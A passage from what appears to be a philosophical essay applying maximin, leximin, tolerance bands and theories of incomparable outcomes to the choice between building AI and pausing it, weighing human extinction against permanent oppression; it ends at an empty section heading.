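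Mowshowitz mentions a poll, closer to Bostrom's question, on how much risk of extinction people would accept in return for much longer lives. A majority would accept less than 1%. This suggests that many people don't judge such gambles by expected years of life alone. They might care about future generations, dislike risk, or doubt that the longer lives would be worth having, but we can't tell which from the result. Nor can we tell how they would rank extinction against permanent oppression.

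### A tie, parity or a moral disagreement?

Extinction is worse than a permanent ban, both for people now alive and for future generations, so the two are not tied, and they don't seem to be on a par either. People may disagree about how much worse extinction is, but maximin uses only the ranking. Those who think the ban is worse, because human life contains so much suffering, also have a definite ranking.

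E and O are harder to compare because the considerations conflict. Someone who accepts a single simple moral theory may still have no difficulty. E is worse if only the lifespans of existing people matter, and O is worse if only the amount of suffering matters. Two people who hold these theories can each be right about which outcome is worse in the respect they have in mind, while disagreeing about which respect should govern the choice. This disagreement between moral theories gives us no reason to think that E and O are on a par.

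Being unsure which theory is correct is also different from parity. One theory may be correct and may rank E against O, and then the unsure person doesn't know the ranking. Parity becomes a serious possibility if the correct view gives weight to survival, freedom and suffering, and allows more than one way of balancing them.

Bostrom's remarks about his assumptions allow for both situations. He says that concern for existing people might be one component of a more complex view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where different moral theories have representatives. In a complex view, E and O could be on a par because of how the components combine. In a moral parliament, each caucus could have a definite ranking of E and O, and the caucuses would need a way to decide together when their rankings differ.

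A person who hesitates to rank E and O can look for the cause by supposing that one theory is true. If her hesitation disappears, it probably came from uncertainty about which theory to accept. If she already gives weight to several considerations and still can't rank E and O after settling every relevant fact, parity and vagueness are better explanations.

Much of the public disagreement about pausing is over how likely the catastrophes are rather than which would be worse. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* opposes a police state but accepts that a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would be worse than one. It argues that the evidence for such a catastrophe is too weak. Scher and colleagues think a halt would make authoritarian rule *less* likely than the present course. Maximin and leximin don't take these probabilities into account.

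## What does leximin choose when the worst outcomes cannot be ranked?

Leximin compares second-worst outcomes only when the worst ones tie exactly. Suppose extinction (E) and permanent oppression (O) are unranked, meaning the chooser can't say that either is worse or that they are equally bad. We could extend leximin to this case in two ways. The *tie method* treats unranked outcomes as tied and moves on to the second-worst. The *rankings method* applies leximin within every admissible ranking (a complete ordering that settles the open comparisons in a permissible way) and keeps the options that win in at least one.

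### Treating unranked outcomes as tied

If the catastrophes don't settle the choice, it seems reasonable to let the next-worst outcomes settle it. The tie method does this, and it selects building over pausing because 30 exceeds 20. The trouble starts when there is a third option. Suppose we could also build AI more cautiously ("safer build"), which would delay any extinction by ten years (E+) but bring smaller benefits if all goes well.

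| Option | Worst outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Build | E | 30 |
| Pause | O | 20 |
| Safer build | E+ | 10 |

E+ is better than E, and O is unranked against both. The tie method therefore runs into the same cycle as anyone who says that E and E+ both tie exactly with O. Build beats pause because 30 exceeds 20, pause beats safer build because 20 exceeds 10, and safer build beats build because E+ is better than E. Every option loses to another, so none is best. (Tolerance bands can cause similar cycles.)

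A government that compares two options and then compares the winner with the third always ends up with the option it considers last. If it first compares build with pause, build wins but then loses to safer build. Pause beats safer build, so starting with those two leads to build. An official who wants to build AI can therefore get that result by making sure the option is considered last.

We could say that all three options are acceptable, since each beats one rival and loses to another. But then ruling out pausing would make build unacceptable, since build loses to safer build. This violates a central requirement on choice, the economist Amartya Sen's "property α". As Stewart (2025) describes it in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, an acceptable option must remain acceptable when other options are removed.

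### Using every admissible ranking

The rankings method avoids the cycle. Every admissible ranking puts E+ above E, which leaves five places for O.

| Admissible ranking, from best to worst | Leximin's choice |
|---|---|
| O, E+, E | Pause |
| O and E+ tied, then E | Pause, because 20 exceeds 10 |
| E+, O, E | Safer build |
| E+, then O and E tied | Safer build |
| E+, E, O | Safer build |

Leximin rules out build because safer build has a better worst outcome in every ranking. Pause and safer build remain because each is best under at least one ranking.

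This way of choosing has a property that economists call path independence: dividing the options into groups, choosing from each group and then choosing among the winners gives the same result as choosing from all the options at once. If *C*(*S*) is the set of acceptable options in a menu *S*, then for any menus *S* and *T*,

*C*(*S* ∪ *T*) = *C*(*C*(*S*) ∪ *C*(*T*)).

For example, if the government starts with build and pause, the rankings method keeps both, because some admissible rankings put E above O and others put O above E. When the government adds safer build, build drops out. If it starts with build and safer build, build drops out immediately. Either way, pause and safer build are left at the end, so an official gains nothing by controlling the agenda.

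As Stewart explains, Mark Aizerman and Andrew Malishevski proved that for any path-independent way of choosing from a finite set, there is a set of complete rankings of the options such that an option is acceptable if and only if it comes top in at least one of them. Stewart interprets the rankings as "rival but permissible assessments" of the options. In our case, each admissible ranking of the catastrophes gives one leximin ranking of build, pause and safer build.

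No single complete ranking of the options could produce these choices. Build and pause are both acceptable when they are the only options, but only pause is acceptable once safer build is available. Under a complete ranking, build and pause would have to be tied for both to be acceptable in the first case, so adding safer build would leave either both of them acceptable or neither.

The philosopher Martin Peterson has tentatively proposed that if two options are incomparable and it is rational to choose one, it is also rational to choose the other. This rule would make build acceptable again, because build is incomparable with pause, which is acceptable. Stewart points out that path-independent choice doesn't support the rule. The rule also looks wrong here, because it would allow someone to choose build even though safer build has a better worst outcome on every permissible view.

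Dropping an option is harder to defend when no single rival beats it in every ranking. In an example of Stewart's, one ranking puts X first, Y second and Z third, and another reverses the order. Y drops out because it never comes first. A compromise between building and pausing could drop out in the same way. Suppose that in the worst outcome of a partial pause, half of humanity dies and the rest live under the regime, and that its second outcome is 25. Suppose also that every admissible ranking places this worst outcome between E and O. The partial pause then loses to pause if O is better than E, and to build if E is better than O. If all three worst outcomes tie, it loses to build, whose second outcome is 30. Someone who wants to hedge between the two catastrophes may think ruling out the partial pause is a mistake.

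The rankings method doesn't prevent every bad sequence of choices either. Like Sartre's student in Broome's version, someone may give up safer build for pause and then, once safer build is no longer available, give up pause for build. Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a similar cycle in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, in which a person keeps losing money by paying a little for one of the swaps each time around. They suggest that people might avoid this by sticking to plans or taking their earlier choices into account. The tie method is more exposed to such losses because it requires every swap in the cycle, whereas the rankings method requires only the swap from build to safer build.

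### Why the second-worst outcomes rarely matter

Suppose the only options are build and pause. In the earlier model, E scores −100 and O scores −100*w*, where the weight *w* of lost freedom may be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. Leximin selects pause at every weight below 1 and build at every weight above 1. The 30 and the 20 matter only when *w* is exactly 1. E and O then tie, and leximin selects build.

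That single weight doesn't change which options remain, because build already wins at 1.1 and pause at 0.9. Both would remain even if the 30 became 30 million, or if build scored 20 and pause scored 30. Within an admissible ranking, the second-worst outcomes matter only if the worst ones are exactly equal. So, contrary to the tie method, the second-worst outcomes don't decide the choice merely because E and O can't be ranked.

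This doesn't depend on the details of the model. Every admissible ranking puts a later extinction above an earlier one, so given a series of extinctions, each later than the last, any single ranking ties O with at most one of them.

The second-worst outcomes can affect which options remain when the worst outcomes tie only at the edge of the range of weights. Suppose build's worst outcome is the extinction that scores −80, which ties with O, pause's worst outcome, at a weight of 0.8 and is better at every other weight. Pause can then win only at 0.8, where the second-worst outcomes break the tie. If these are 30 for build and 20 for pause, build wins at every weight and pause drops out. If build's second-worst outcome is 10 instead, pause wins at 0.8 and remains.

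### Vagueness, parity and ignorance

When all three options are available, pause wins at weights up to 0.95 and safer build wins at higher weights. The implication for the chooser depends on what the weights represent.

If "worse" is vague, each weight is one way of making the word precise. It is then false that leximin selects build. It is neither true nor false that it selects pause, and the same goes for safer build. But it is true that leximin selects exactly one of those two, because exactly one wins at each weight, so the chooser can't say that leximin permits both. Broome holds that vagueness about which option is better can carry over to what people ought to do. On that view, it may be indeterminate whether she may choose pause, and likewise whether she may choose safer build.

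If E and O are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense, each weight gives a permissible set of preferences. A person whose preferences fit a weight of 0.9 may pause, and one whose preferences fit 1.1 may choose safer build. Neither is making a mistake, and neither may choose build. If E and O are incomparable on his definition, neither a preference between them nor indifference is permissible, so there are no admissible rankings for the rankings method to use.

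If the chooser simply doesn't know the correct weight, there is still one correct weight, and leximin has one correct answer. She can rule out build, but she doesn't know whether the answer is pause or safer build. Unlike in the other cases, it makes sense for her to ask how likely each answer is. If she thought every weight from 0.8 to 1.2 equally likely, pause would have a 37.5% chance of being leximin's choice and safer build a 62.5% chance. The chance that E and O tie exactly would be zero. Epistemicists would describe a vague comparison in much the same way, except that they would say no amount of research could reveal the correct weight.

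### When either course could end in either catastrophe

So far, each option has had only one possible catastrophe, but in reality either option could end in extinction or permanent oppression. Bales and colleagues criticize maximin on similar grounds, arguing that the outcome you fear most might happen whatever you do, so maximin may permit every option.

Leximin can sometimes choose between options even when their worst outcomes cannot be ranked. Suppose build and pause could each end in E or O, and that their third outcomes are 30 and 20 respectively. In every admissible ranking, the two options tie on their worst and second-worst outcomes, so leximin selects build because 30 exceeds 20. E and O don't need to be ranked because each option contains both. But this depends on the catastrophes being exactly the same in both options. Let O+ be a slightly milder version of O.

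| Possible outcomes of build | Possible outcomes of pause | Leximin's choice |
|---|---|---|
| E, O and 30 | E, O and 20 | Build in every ranking |
| E, O and 30 | E+, O+ and 20 | Pause in every ranking |
| E, O+ and 30 | E+, O and 20 | Pause in some rankings, build in others |

In the second row, pausing slightly improves both catastrophes. We can prove that maximin and leximin select it in every admissible ranking:

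1. In any admissible ranking, the worst outcome of pause is either E+ or O+.
2. If it is E+, it is better than E. Build could end in E, so E is at least as good as build's worst outcome.
3. If it is O+, it is better than O. Build could end in O, so O is at least as good as build's worst outcome.
4. Either way, the worst outcome of pause is better than the worst outcome of build.

The tie method gives no clear answer because the result depends on how we order the tied outcomes. E and O count as tied, so either could come first in build's list, and either E+ or O+ could come first in pause's. If we compare E with E+, pause wins. If we compare E with O+ and then O with E+, both comparisons count as ties, and we go on to the third outcomes, where build wins.

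The third row may be more realistic. A pause might delay extinction, but a regime designed to enforce the pause might be harsher than one that grew out of building AI. If O is much better than E, leximin chooses Pause, because the worst outcome of Pause is E+ and the worst outcome of Build is E. If O is much worse than E, leximin chooses Build, because the worst outcome of Build is O+ and the worst outcome of Pause is O.

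### Does it matter when each catastrophe would happen?

The proof uses only the list of possible outcomes for each option, and ignores which state of the world each outcome belongs to. An example shows why this is controversial. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard to control, building it causes extinction, while under a pause, fear of AI keeps the pause in place and its enforcement becomes oppressive. If it is easy to control, building it lets the people who control it oppress everyone permanently, while under a pause, governments lose their fear of AI, the pause collapses, and a war causes extinction ten years later.

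| Option | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Build | E | O |
| Pause | O+ | E+ |

Suppose that O+ cannot be ranked against E, and E+ cannot be ranked against O. Pausing offers a better version of each catastrophe, but there is no state in which we can say that pausing turns out better.

Caspar Hare discovered this problem. His *Take the sugar* (2010) considers someone who has no preference between two items and would still have none if either became slightly better. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* uses vouchers for a skiing holiday and a beach holiday as the items. A coin toss determines which voucher goes in which of two closed boxes, and someone then adds $20 to one of the boxes. The question is whether you must take the box with the money.

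There are good arguments both for preferring the box with the money and for having no preference. The box with the money gives you the same chance of each holiday as the other box, plus $20. But if you looked inside both boxes, you would have no preference between the skiing holiday and the beach holiday, whichever came with the $20. Hare suggests that if you would have no preference when fully informed, it seems permissible to have none now.

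Hare leans toward prospectism, under which an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of completing your preferences. This is like the rankings method with expected utility in place of leximin, and it requires you to take the money. Hare also describes a rival theory, deferentialism, that permits you to take either box. Peterson raises a money-pump objection to prospectism, which *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) tries to meet by refining the theory.

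### The case for permitting either option

Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an option is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Both boxes meet this condition. Miriam Schoenfield defends a similar principle that links options' expected value to what a person knows about their actual value. Doody quotes her worry that theories that require you to take the money impose "requirements that transcend what we actually care about".

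Rabinowicz, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, rejects principles on which a relation that holds between the outcomes of two options in every state must also hold between the options. Suppose one bet pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $1 if it lands tails. Their outcomes are unequal in both states, yet the bets are equally good. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) uses a similar example against Hare's argument about full information. You should be indifferent between the two bets now, even though your fully informed self would not be. So we need a special reason to defer to your informed self about *not preferring* one option to another.

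One possible reason is that the point of choosing well is to get better outcomes, so a state in which neither outcome is better should count for neither option. Francis and Gustafsson show that this principle leads to a cycle. Suppose three states are equally likely, A+ is better than A, and B is unranked against both.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
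| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble is better than the second in State 1, and their outcomes are unranked in the other two states. If those states count for neither gamble, the first gamble is better overall. By the same reasoning, the second is better than the third and the third is better than the first. The tie method failed for much the same reason, because it also treated unranked outcomes as if they cancelled out.

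If Competitiveness concerns how bad the outcomes are, and not just what someone prefers, it has a further weakness when applied to catastrophes. It supports building only if E and O are on a par or incomparable, so that building is no worse than pausing in either state. The comparison might instead be vague. In any admissible ranking where O is at least as good as E, O+ is better than E, so pausing is better if AI is hard to control. In any ranking where E is better than O, E+ is better than O, so pausing is better if AI is easy to control. Since building is worse in at least one state in every ranking, it is true that building is worse in one of the states, even though it may be indeterminate which. Competitiveness then doesn't permit building. The same is true if the chooser merely doesn't know which catastrophe is worse.

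### The case for requiring the improvement

Rabinowicz's main argument adds a third option, "switched build", which leads to O if AI is hard to control and E if it is easy to control. Pause is better than switched build in both states, because O+ is better than O and E+ is better than E. Build leads to the same two catastrophes as switched build, but with the states swapped, and the two states are equally likely. If swapping the states doesn't affect how good an option is, build and switched build are equally good, so pause is better than build.

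Doody presents this argument as a conflict between four principles: (1) switching outcomes between equally likely states makes no difference; (2) an option that is better in every state is better overall; (3) anything better than one of two equally good options is better than the other; and (4) nobody has to prefer an option to one that is not worse in any state. Anyone who accepts unranked outcomes must give up at least one. Most of the dispute is over (1) and (4). A defender of (4) can say that switching outcomes matters because it changes what you know about how the options compare in the actual world. You know that build and switched build will have unranked outcomes, so you have no reason to treat them as equals.

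Ralf Bader sides with Rabinowicz. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends comparing gambles by stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are unranked. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. In the AI example, both options give a 50% chance of something at least as good as E and a 50% chance of something at least as good as O. Pausing dominates building because it also gives a 50% chance of something at least as good as E+, while building gives no chance of that.

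Rabinowicz also offers an argument that uses complete rankings. Suppose *w* is 0.9 and O+ scores five points more than O. From best to worst, the order is O+ (−85), O (−90), E+ (−95) and E (−100). If AI is hard to control, pausing gives the best outcome and building gives the worst. If AI is easy to control, building gives the second-best and pausing the third-best. The gap between first and fourth place is bigger than the gap between second and third, whatever scores represent the order. So if the two states are equally likely, pausing's advantage in the first outweighs building's advantage in the second. Rabinowicz shows that this holds for every complete ranking in which O+ is above O and E+ is above E.

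Francis and Gustafsson's newer argument starts from a case that involves no unranked outcomes. Someone who prefers both an apple and an orange to poison should not care which side of a fair coin gives her the apple and which gives her the poison. The same applies to the orange and the poison. The argument then turns to four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
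|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Second | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Fourth | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap between poison and a fruit, so she should be indifferent between the first and the fourth. These two gambles have the same outcome in State 3, so we can ignore that state. In the other two, the apple and the orange have changed places. She should therefore not care which state gives her which fruit, even if she can't rank apples against oranges. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of its assumptions: that indifference is transitive, that we can ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome, or that swapping a fruit with poison makes no difference.

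### Reasons and probabilities

Hare also argues more simply that the extra money is a reason to take the sweetened box, and that nothing counts in favor of the other one. Bales and colleagues reply that we can't always divide outcomes into parts in this way. In their example, a coin toss determines what is in two boxes. If the coin lands heads, the first box contains a suit-shop voucher and a suit, and the second contains a casual clothes voucher and a suit. If it lands tails, the first contains the casual clothes voucher and the second contains the suit-shop voucher. The first box also contains an extra dollar either way. Apart from the dollar, each item is equally likely to be in either box. But if what you want most by far is to have both casual clothes and a suit, you should take the second box, because only that box could give you both.

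This shows that adding up separate items can be misleading when their value depends on what comes with them. It is less of a problem when the features are independent. For example, Francis and Gustafsson imagine two gambles that each use a coin toss to decide between careers in law and poetry, but one adds $1 to the salary in both careers. The chances of a fulfilling career are the same in both gambles, but the one with the extra dollar pays better on average. The argument about pausing doesn't depend on adding up separate items, since we stipulated that, taken as a whole, E+ is better than E and O+ is better than O.

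Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism's verdict depends too heavily on equal chances. If a die decides which voucher goes in which box, so that one arrangement has a probability of 1/6 and the other 5/6, prospectism may permit you to take the box without the money. Rabinowicz accepts a similar limit on his own argument. He thinks the two options may be incommensurable when the chances are far from equal, but not when the chances are nearly equal.

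Maximin and leximin have no such limit, because neither rule uses probabilities. Under both, pausing is the best option in every admissible ranking, whether the chance that AI is hard to control is 50% or 1%.

Doody uses another version of the holiday case to challenge the view that rationality requires choosing the improvement. You can pay $2.50 to guarantee that you get the box with the extra $20, which leaves you with a holiday and $17.50. Or you can roll a die for free. If it lands on 1, you get the box without the money, and otherwise you get the box with the full $20. Rolling the die has a 5/6 chance of turning out better than paying, and it never turns out worse, since the outcomes are unranked if the die lands on 1. It is hard to believe that rationality requires you to pay.

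But Doody argues that other plausible principles do require it, at least if you value money in proportion to its amount and independently of the holidays. Paying is better than getting the other box with $17 added. That is better than the other box with a 5/6 chance of $20.25, which is worth $16.875 on average. And that is better than rolling the die, which offers only a 5/6 chance of $20. Doody accepts that we could give up any of the conflicting principles, but considers it most promising either to reject transitivity or to accept that you can be required to avoid an option that is never worse and probably better.

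Maximin and leximin also require you to pay. In every admissible ranking, the worst result of rolling the die is the less attractive holiday with no money. Paying guarantees at least that holiday with $17.50. They would still require this if the fee were $19.99 and the die had a million sides.

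## What changes if small differences between worst outcomes are ignored?

Leximin lets even a tiny difference between worst outcomes settle the choice. Anyone who finds this absurd can add a tolerance band of width epsilon (ε), so that the rule treats two worst outcomes as equal if they differ by ε or less.

### Maximin with a tolerance band

We can call the new rule epsilon-maximin. It compares two options as follows:

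1. If the scores of the two worst outcomes differ by more than ε, choose the option whose worst outcome is better.
2. If they differ by ε or less, choose the option whose second-worst outcome is better.

Measurement error is one reason to want a band. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Tversky (1969) imagines an employer who cares far more about intelligence than about experience, but knows that intelligence tests are not perfectly reliable. If two candidates' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Any scores we gave to extinction and permanent oppression would be much less reliable than IQ scores.

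A small difference between unreliable scores is still evidence. If errors are equally likely in either direction, a candidate who scores 2 points higher than another on a test is probably brighter. Someone who thinks that any real difference between worst outcomes outweighs everything else has no reason to discard such evidence.

The other reason for a band is that a difference may be real but too small to matter morally, such as one hour less in a cell for one of the regime's prisoners.

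Both reasons require cardinal scores, whereas plain maximin needs only the order of the outcomes.

### A cycle among three options

Suppose someone has scored the outcomes of three options, with higher scores for better outcomes, and has set ε at 1.

| Option | Worst outcome | Second-worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 30 |
| Pause | 1 | 20 |
| Permanent ban | 2 | 10 |

Strict leximin selects the ban, because 2 is the highest of the worst scores. Epsilon-maximin gives these results:

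- Build beats Pause. Their worst scores differ by 1, which is within the band, and 30 exceeds 20.
- Pause beats the ban. Their worst scores also differ by 1, and 20 exceeds 10.
- The ban beats Build. Their worst scores differ by 2, which is outside the band.

Every option loses to another, as also happens when leximin treats unranked outcomes as tied, so whichever option comes last again wins.

The cycle depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If we square every score, the worst scores become 0, 1 and 4, and the ban beats both rivals by more than 1. Maximin selects the ban with either set of scores.

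### Screening all the options at once

We can avoid the cycle by comparing all the options together. The screening version of the rule keeps every option whose worst score is within ε of the highest worst score, then selects the one with the best second-worst outcome. In the example, the highest worst score is 2, so Pause and the ban stay and Build drops out. Pause then wins because its second-worst score is 20, while the ban's is 10.

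Now suppose the ban becomes impossible. The best worst-case score is then 1, so Build and Pause both remain eligible, and Build wins because 30 exceeds 20. Removing the ban changes the choice from Pause to Build, even though the ban would not have been chosen.

This breaks property α, the requirement that an acceptable option stay acceptable when other options disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) also gives its other name, "Chernoff", and states it formally. If *C*(*T*) is the set of acceptable options in a menu *T*, then for any smaller menu *S* contained in *T*,

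*S* ∩ *C*(*T*) ⊆ *C*(*S*).

Here *T* contains all three options and *S* contains Build and Pause. Pause is in *C*(*T*) and in *S*, but not in *C*(*S*).

Property α is controversial. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Erna politely declines the last piece of fruit in a basket, an apple, but would take the apple if there were also an orange. With the orange there, taking the apple no longer means taking the last piece. A permanent ban could matter in a similar way if its availability were evidence that governments can enforce strict controls. But such evidence should change the scores for pausing, and in our example they stay the same. The ban affects the choice only by raising the best worst score from 1 to 2, which puts Build outside the band. An official who wants a pause could therefore get one by adding a ban that nobody supports to the options.

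### Where the cycle comes from

Theories of preference usually assume that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. The encyclopedia describes a familiar counterexample with 1,000 cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, and each later cup has one more grain than the one before. Someone who dislikes sweet coffee is indifferent between neighboring cups because nobody can taste the difference, but she prefers the first cup to the last.

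Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, developed a theory of preferences like these, in which people notice a difference in utility only if it is large enough. In the simplest version, a person prefers A to B only if A's score exceeds B's by more than a fixed threshold ε. Luce called the resulting ordering a semiorder.

A semiorder by itself contains no cycles, because if A beats B by more than ε and B beats C by more than ε, then A beats C by more than 2ε. But being too close to call is not transitive. The scores 0 and 1 can be within ε of each other, and so can 1 and 2, even though 0 and 2 are not. Epsilon-maximin creates a cycle by using the second-worst outcomes to rank the close pairs.

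Tversky called this combination a lexicographic semiorder. He gave three job applicants intelligence scores of 2, 3 and 4 and experience scores of 6, 4 and 2, all in units of ε. Subtracting 2 from each intelligence score and multiplying each experience score by 5 gives the scores of Build, Pause and the ban.

Discounting small differences gradually, instead of ignoring them up to a sharp limit, usually doesn't avoid the cycle. Tversky proved this for rules that take the difference between two options in each dimension, apply an increasing function to it, and add up the results. With three or more dimensions, such a rule is transitive only if every function is linear, so that a difference half as large always counts half as much. With two dimensions, the functions can be curved, but they must have the same shape once we adjust the units.

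To illustrate the result with our three options, suppose a difference of *d* between worst outcomes counts as 5*d*³, while a difference between second-worst outcomes counts at face value. A difference of 1 between worst outcomes then counts as 5, less than the 10 points between neighboring second-worst scores, so Build still beats Pause, and Pause still beats the ban. But a difference of 2 counts as 40, more than the 20 points between second-worst scores of 10 and 30, so the ban still beats Build.

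Tversky also tested whether people choose this way. He offered students five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4. Eight of 18 students seemed to ignore small differences in the odds, so he invited them back for five weekly sessions. Six of the eight made intransitive choices. They tended to pick the larger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when the odds were far apart. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders his data and data from more than 20 other studies, and argues that there is no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. That dispute is about how people choose, so it doesn't affect the objection to epsilon-maximin as advice.

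Tversky doubted that using a band is always irrational. Evaluating complicated options takes effort, and a band can be a good approximation as long as nobody designs the options to exploit it. This condition is hard to meet in a public decision about AI, because the people who draw up the options often have a favorite.

### Leaving close pairs unranked

Computer scientists have a different reason to loosen leximin. When they use it to divide resources fairly, the scores are people's utilities, and an algorithm may find only an approximate solution. Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, define an approximate leximin order for this purpose. It lists each option's scores from lowest to highest. Option *y* beats option *x* if there is some place *k* in the lists such that:

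- at every place before *k*, *y*'s score is at least as high as *x*'s
- at place *k*, *y*'s score is greater than (*x*'s score + ε)/α.

The number α, which is above 0 and at most 1, allows for proportional errors, and ε allows for errors of a fixed size. If α is 1, the second condition means that *y*'s score exceeds *x*'s by more than ε. An option is approximately leximin-optimal if no other option beats it.

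With α and ε both set at 1, the order gives these results for our three options:

- The ban beats Build, because 2 is more than 0 + 1.
- Build and Pause are unranked. Their worst scores are too close for either to win at the first place. Build can't win at the second place because its worst score is lower, and Pause can't because 20 is not more than 30 + 1.
- Pause and the ban are unranked for the same reasons.

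Pause and the ban are therefore both acceptable, and there is no cycle. An option can win on its second-worst outcome only if its worst score is *at least as high* as its rival's, whereas epsilon-maximin allows the worst score to be slightly lower. Build would not beat Pause even if Build's second-worst outcome scored 30 million.

This requirement rules out cycles in general. With α at 1, the proof is short:

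1. Suppose *x* beats *y* at one place in the lists, and *y* beats *z* at the same place or another. Take whichever place comes first.
2. At every earlier place, *x* scores at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*.
3. At the chosen place, one of the two steps is a gain of more than ε and the other is not a loss.
4. So *x* exceeds *z* by more than ε at that place, and *x* beats *z*.

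The approximate order also satisfies property α. Pause is acceptable when the ban is available and remains acceptable when the ban is removed, but Build then becomes acceptable too. This violates property β, which requires two options that are both acceptable in a short list to be either both acceptable or both unacceptable in a longer one. Under this order, the ban's availability therefore still affects whether Build is acceptable, but it never reverses a choice between Build and Pause.

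As ε grows, the order ranks fewer pairs. Hartman and colleagues give an example with three people and three options, whose sorted utilities are (1, 10, 15), (1, 40, 60) and (2, 20, 30). With α at 1 and ε at 0, the third option is best and the first is worst. When ε is 1, the second and third are unranked, but both still beat the first. When ε is 15, only the second still beats the first, and when ε is 45, all three are unranked. Since a larger ε never adds a ranking, the option that strict leximin selects always remains acceptable.

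Hartman and colleagues reject a rule much like the screening version because it can exclude the option leximin selects, which they think an approximation to leximin should accept. Suppose we allow an error of 10%, and the options include (1, 2, 3) and (0.9, 1000, 1000). Leximin selects the first. But if we accept any lowest score of at least 0.9 and then require a second-lowest score close to the best one available, the first option fails because 2 is far below 1,000.

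That is a good objection if the band is meant to allow for errors in applying leximin. It is weaker if the band is there because small differences don't matter morally, since the band should then let an option win on a much better second-worst outcome. The approximate order never lets an option with a lower worst score win this way. For someone who wants the 30 to outweigh a small difference between worst outcomes, it at most permits building, and only when no third option beats building.

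### A later definition

A later paper, *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025), uses a simpler definition that allows only proportional errors. An option is acceptable if, under strict leximin, it is at least as good as every rival after the rival's scores are all reduced by multiplying them by α.

Their example compares the two definitions when α is 0.9 and ε is 0.

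| Sorted scores | 2023 definition | 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 100 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 9, 9, 90 | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
| 9, 50, 50 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 8, 1000, 1000 | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

The second option is the first with every score reduced by 10%, so it meets the later definition. It fails the earlier definition because the third option has the same lowest score and a much higher second-lowest score. In general, every option that meets the earlier definition also meets the later one, and sometimes other options do too. The later definition is more practical because algorithms can find options that meet it in many problems where the earlier definition seems very hard to meet.

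Proportional errors are a poor fit for catastrophes because they require a meaningful zero. With the original scores and α at 0.9, the later definition accepts only the ban. Build could never be acceptable, however low we set α, because its worst score is 0 and any positive fraction of 2 is higher. But if we add 100 to every score, all three options become acceptable, although the differences between them haven't changed. The definition also assumes that no score is negative, and negative scores would cause a further problem because 0.9 times −100 is −90, which is better than −100.

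### Who sets epsilon?

The choice between building and pausing can depend entirely on the width of the band. The table uses the same scores as before and sets α to 1 for the approximate order.

| Epsilon | Epsilon-maximin, Build and Pause only | Epsilon-maximin, all three in pairs | Screening, all three | Approximate order, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to just below 1 | Pause | Ban | Ban | Ban |
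| From 1 to just below 2 | Build | Cycle | Pause | Pause or ban |
| 2 | Build | Build | Build | Any of the three |

Under the screening version, any of the three options can win, depending on ε. Someone who sets ε after seeing the scores is therefore choosing the option, so we need a reason for the value of ε that doesn't depend on which option wins.

For coffee, perception provides a threshold below which differences can be ignored. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the just-noticeable difference, the smallest increase in a stimulus that people can detect with a given probability. According to Weber's law, it is proportional to the size of the original stimulus. But a harm can matter even if nobody would notice the difference. If we applied Weber's law to deaths and set the just-noticeable difference at 1%, we would ignore a difference of up to 80 million deaths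 in a catastrophe that killed 8 billion people, and few people would consider that too small to matter.

We could instead base ε on how much careful people's scores differ. But they might disagree so much about permanent oppression that ε would cover nearly every difference between worst outcomes, and we would then almost always choose by comparing the second-worst outcomes. People also disagree about which differences matter. Tversky notes that the difference between an IQ of 123 and one of 127 may seem significant to some people and negligible to others.

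We could also make ε a fixed share of the whole scale, but then the best outcomes would affect how we compare the worst ones. On Bostrom's scale, which runs to 1,400 more years of life, a 3% band is 42 years wide, so immediate extinction and 40 more years for everyone would count as equally bad. If the best outcome were only 60 more years, a 3% band would be less than two years wide, and extinction would count as worse.

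No choice of ε stops tiny differences from being decisive. Leximin's choice can change suddenly when the difference between worst outcomes reaches zero, and ignoring differences up to ε only moves this jump from zero to ε. In our example, the worst outcomes of Build and Pause differ by exactly 1, so Build wins. If one prisoner under the regime suffered for an hour less, the difference would exceed 1 and Pause would win.

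Small differences can also add up. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person with an implanted device that has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, with a negligible increase in pain. He can never turn it down. Eventually he may be in so much pain that he would give up all the money to return to 0.

A government could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose it considers ten relaxations of its safety rules, one after another, and each lowers the worst score by 1 and raises the second-worst by 10. Under epsilon-maximin with ε at 1, the government would approve each one, but it would reject all ten as a package because the worst score would fall by 10. It could avoid this by comparing each proposal with the original rules, but the band would then work more like a fixed threshold.

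### Why a band is different from parity

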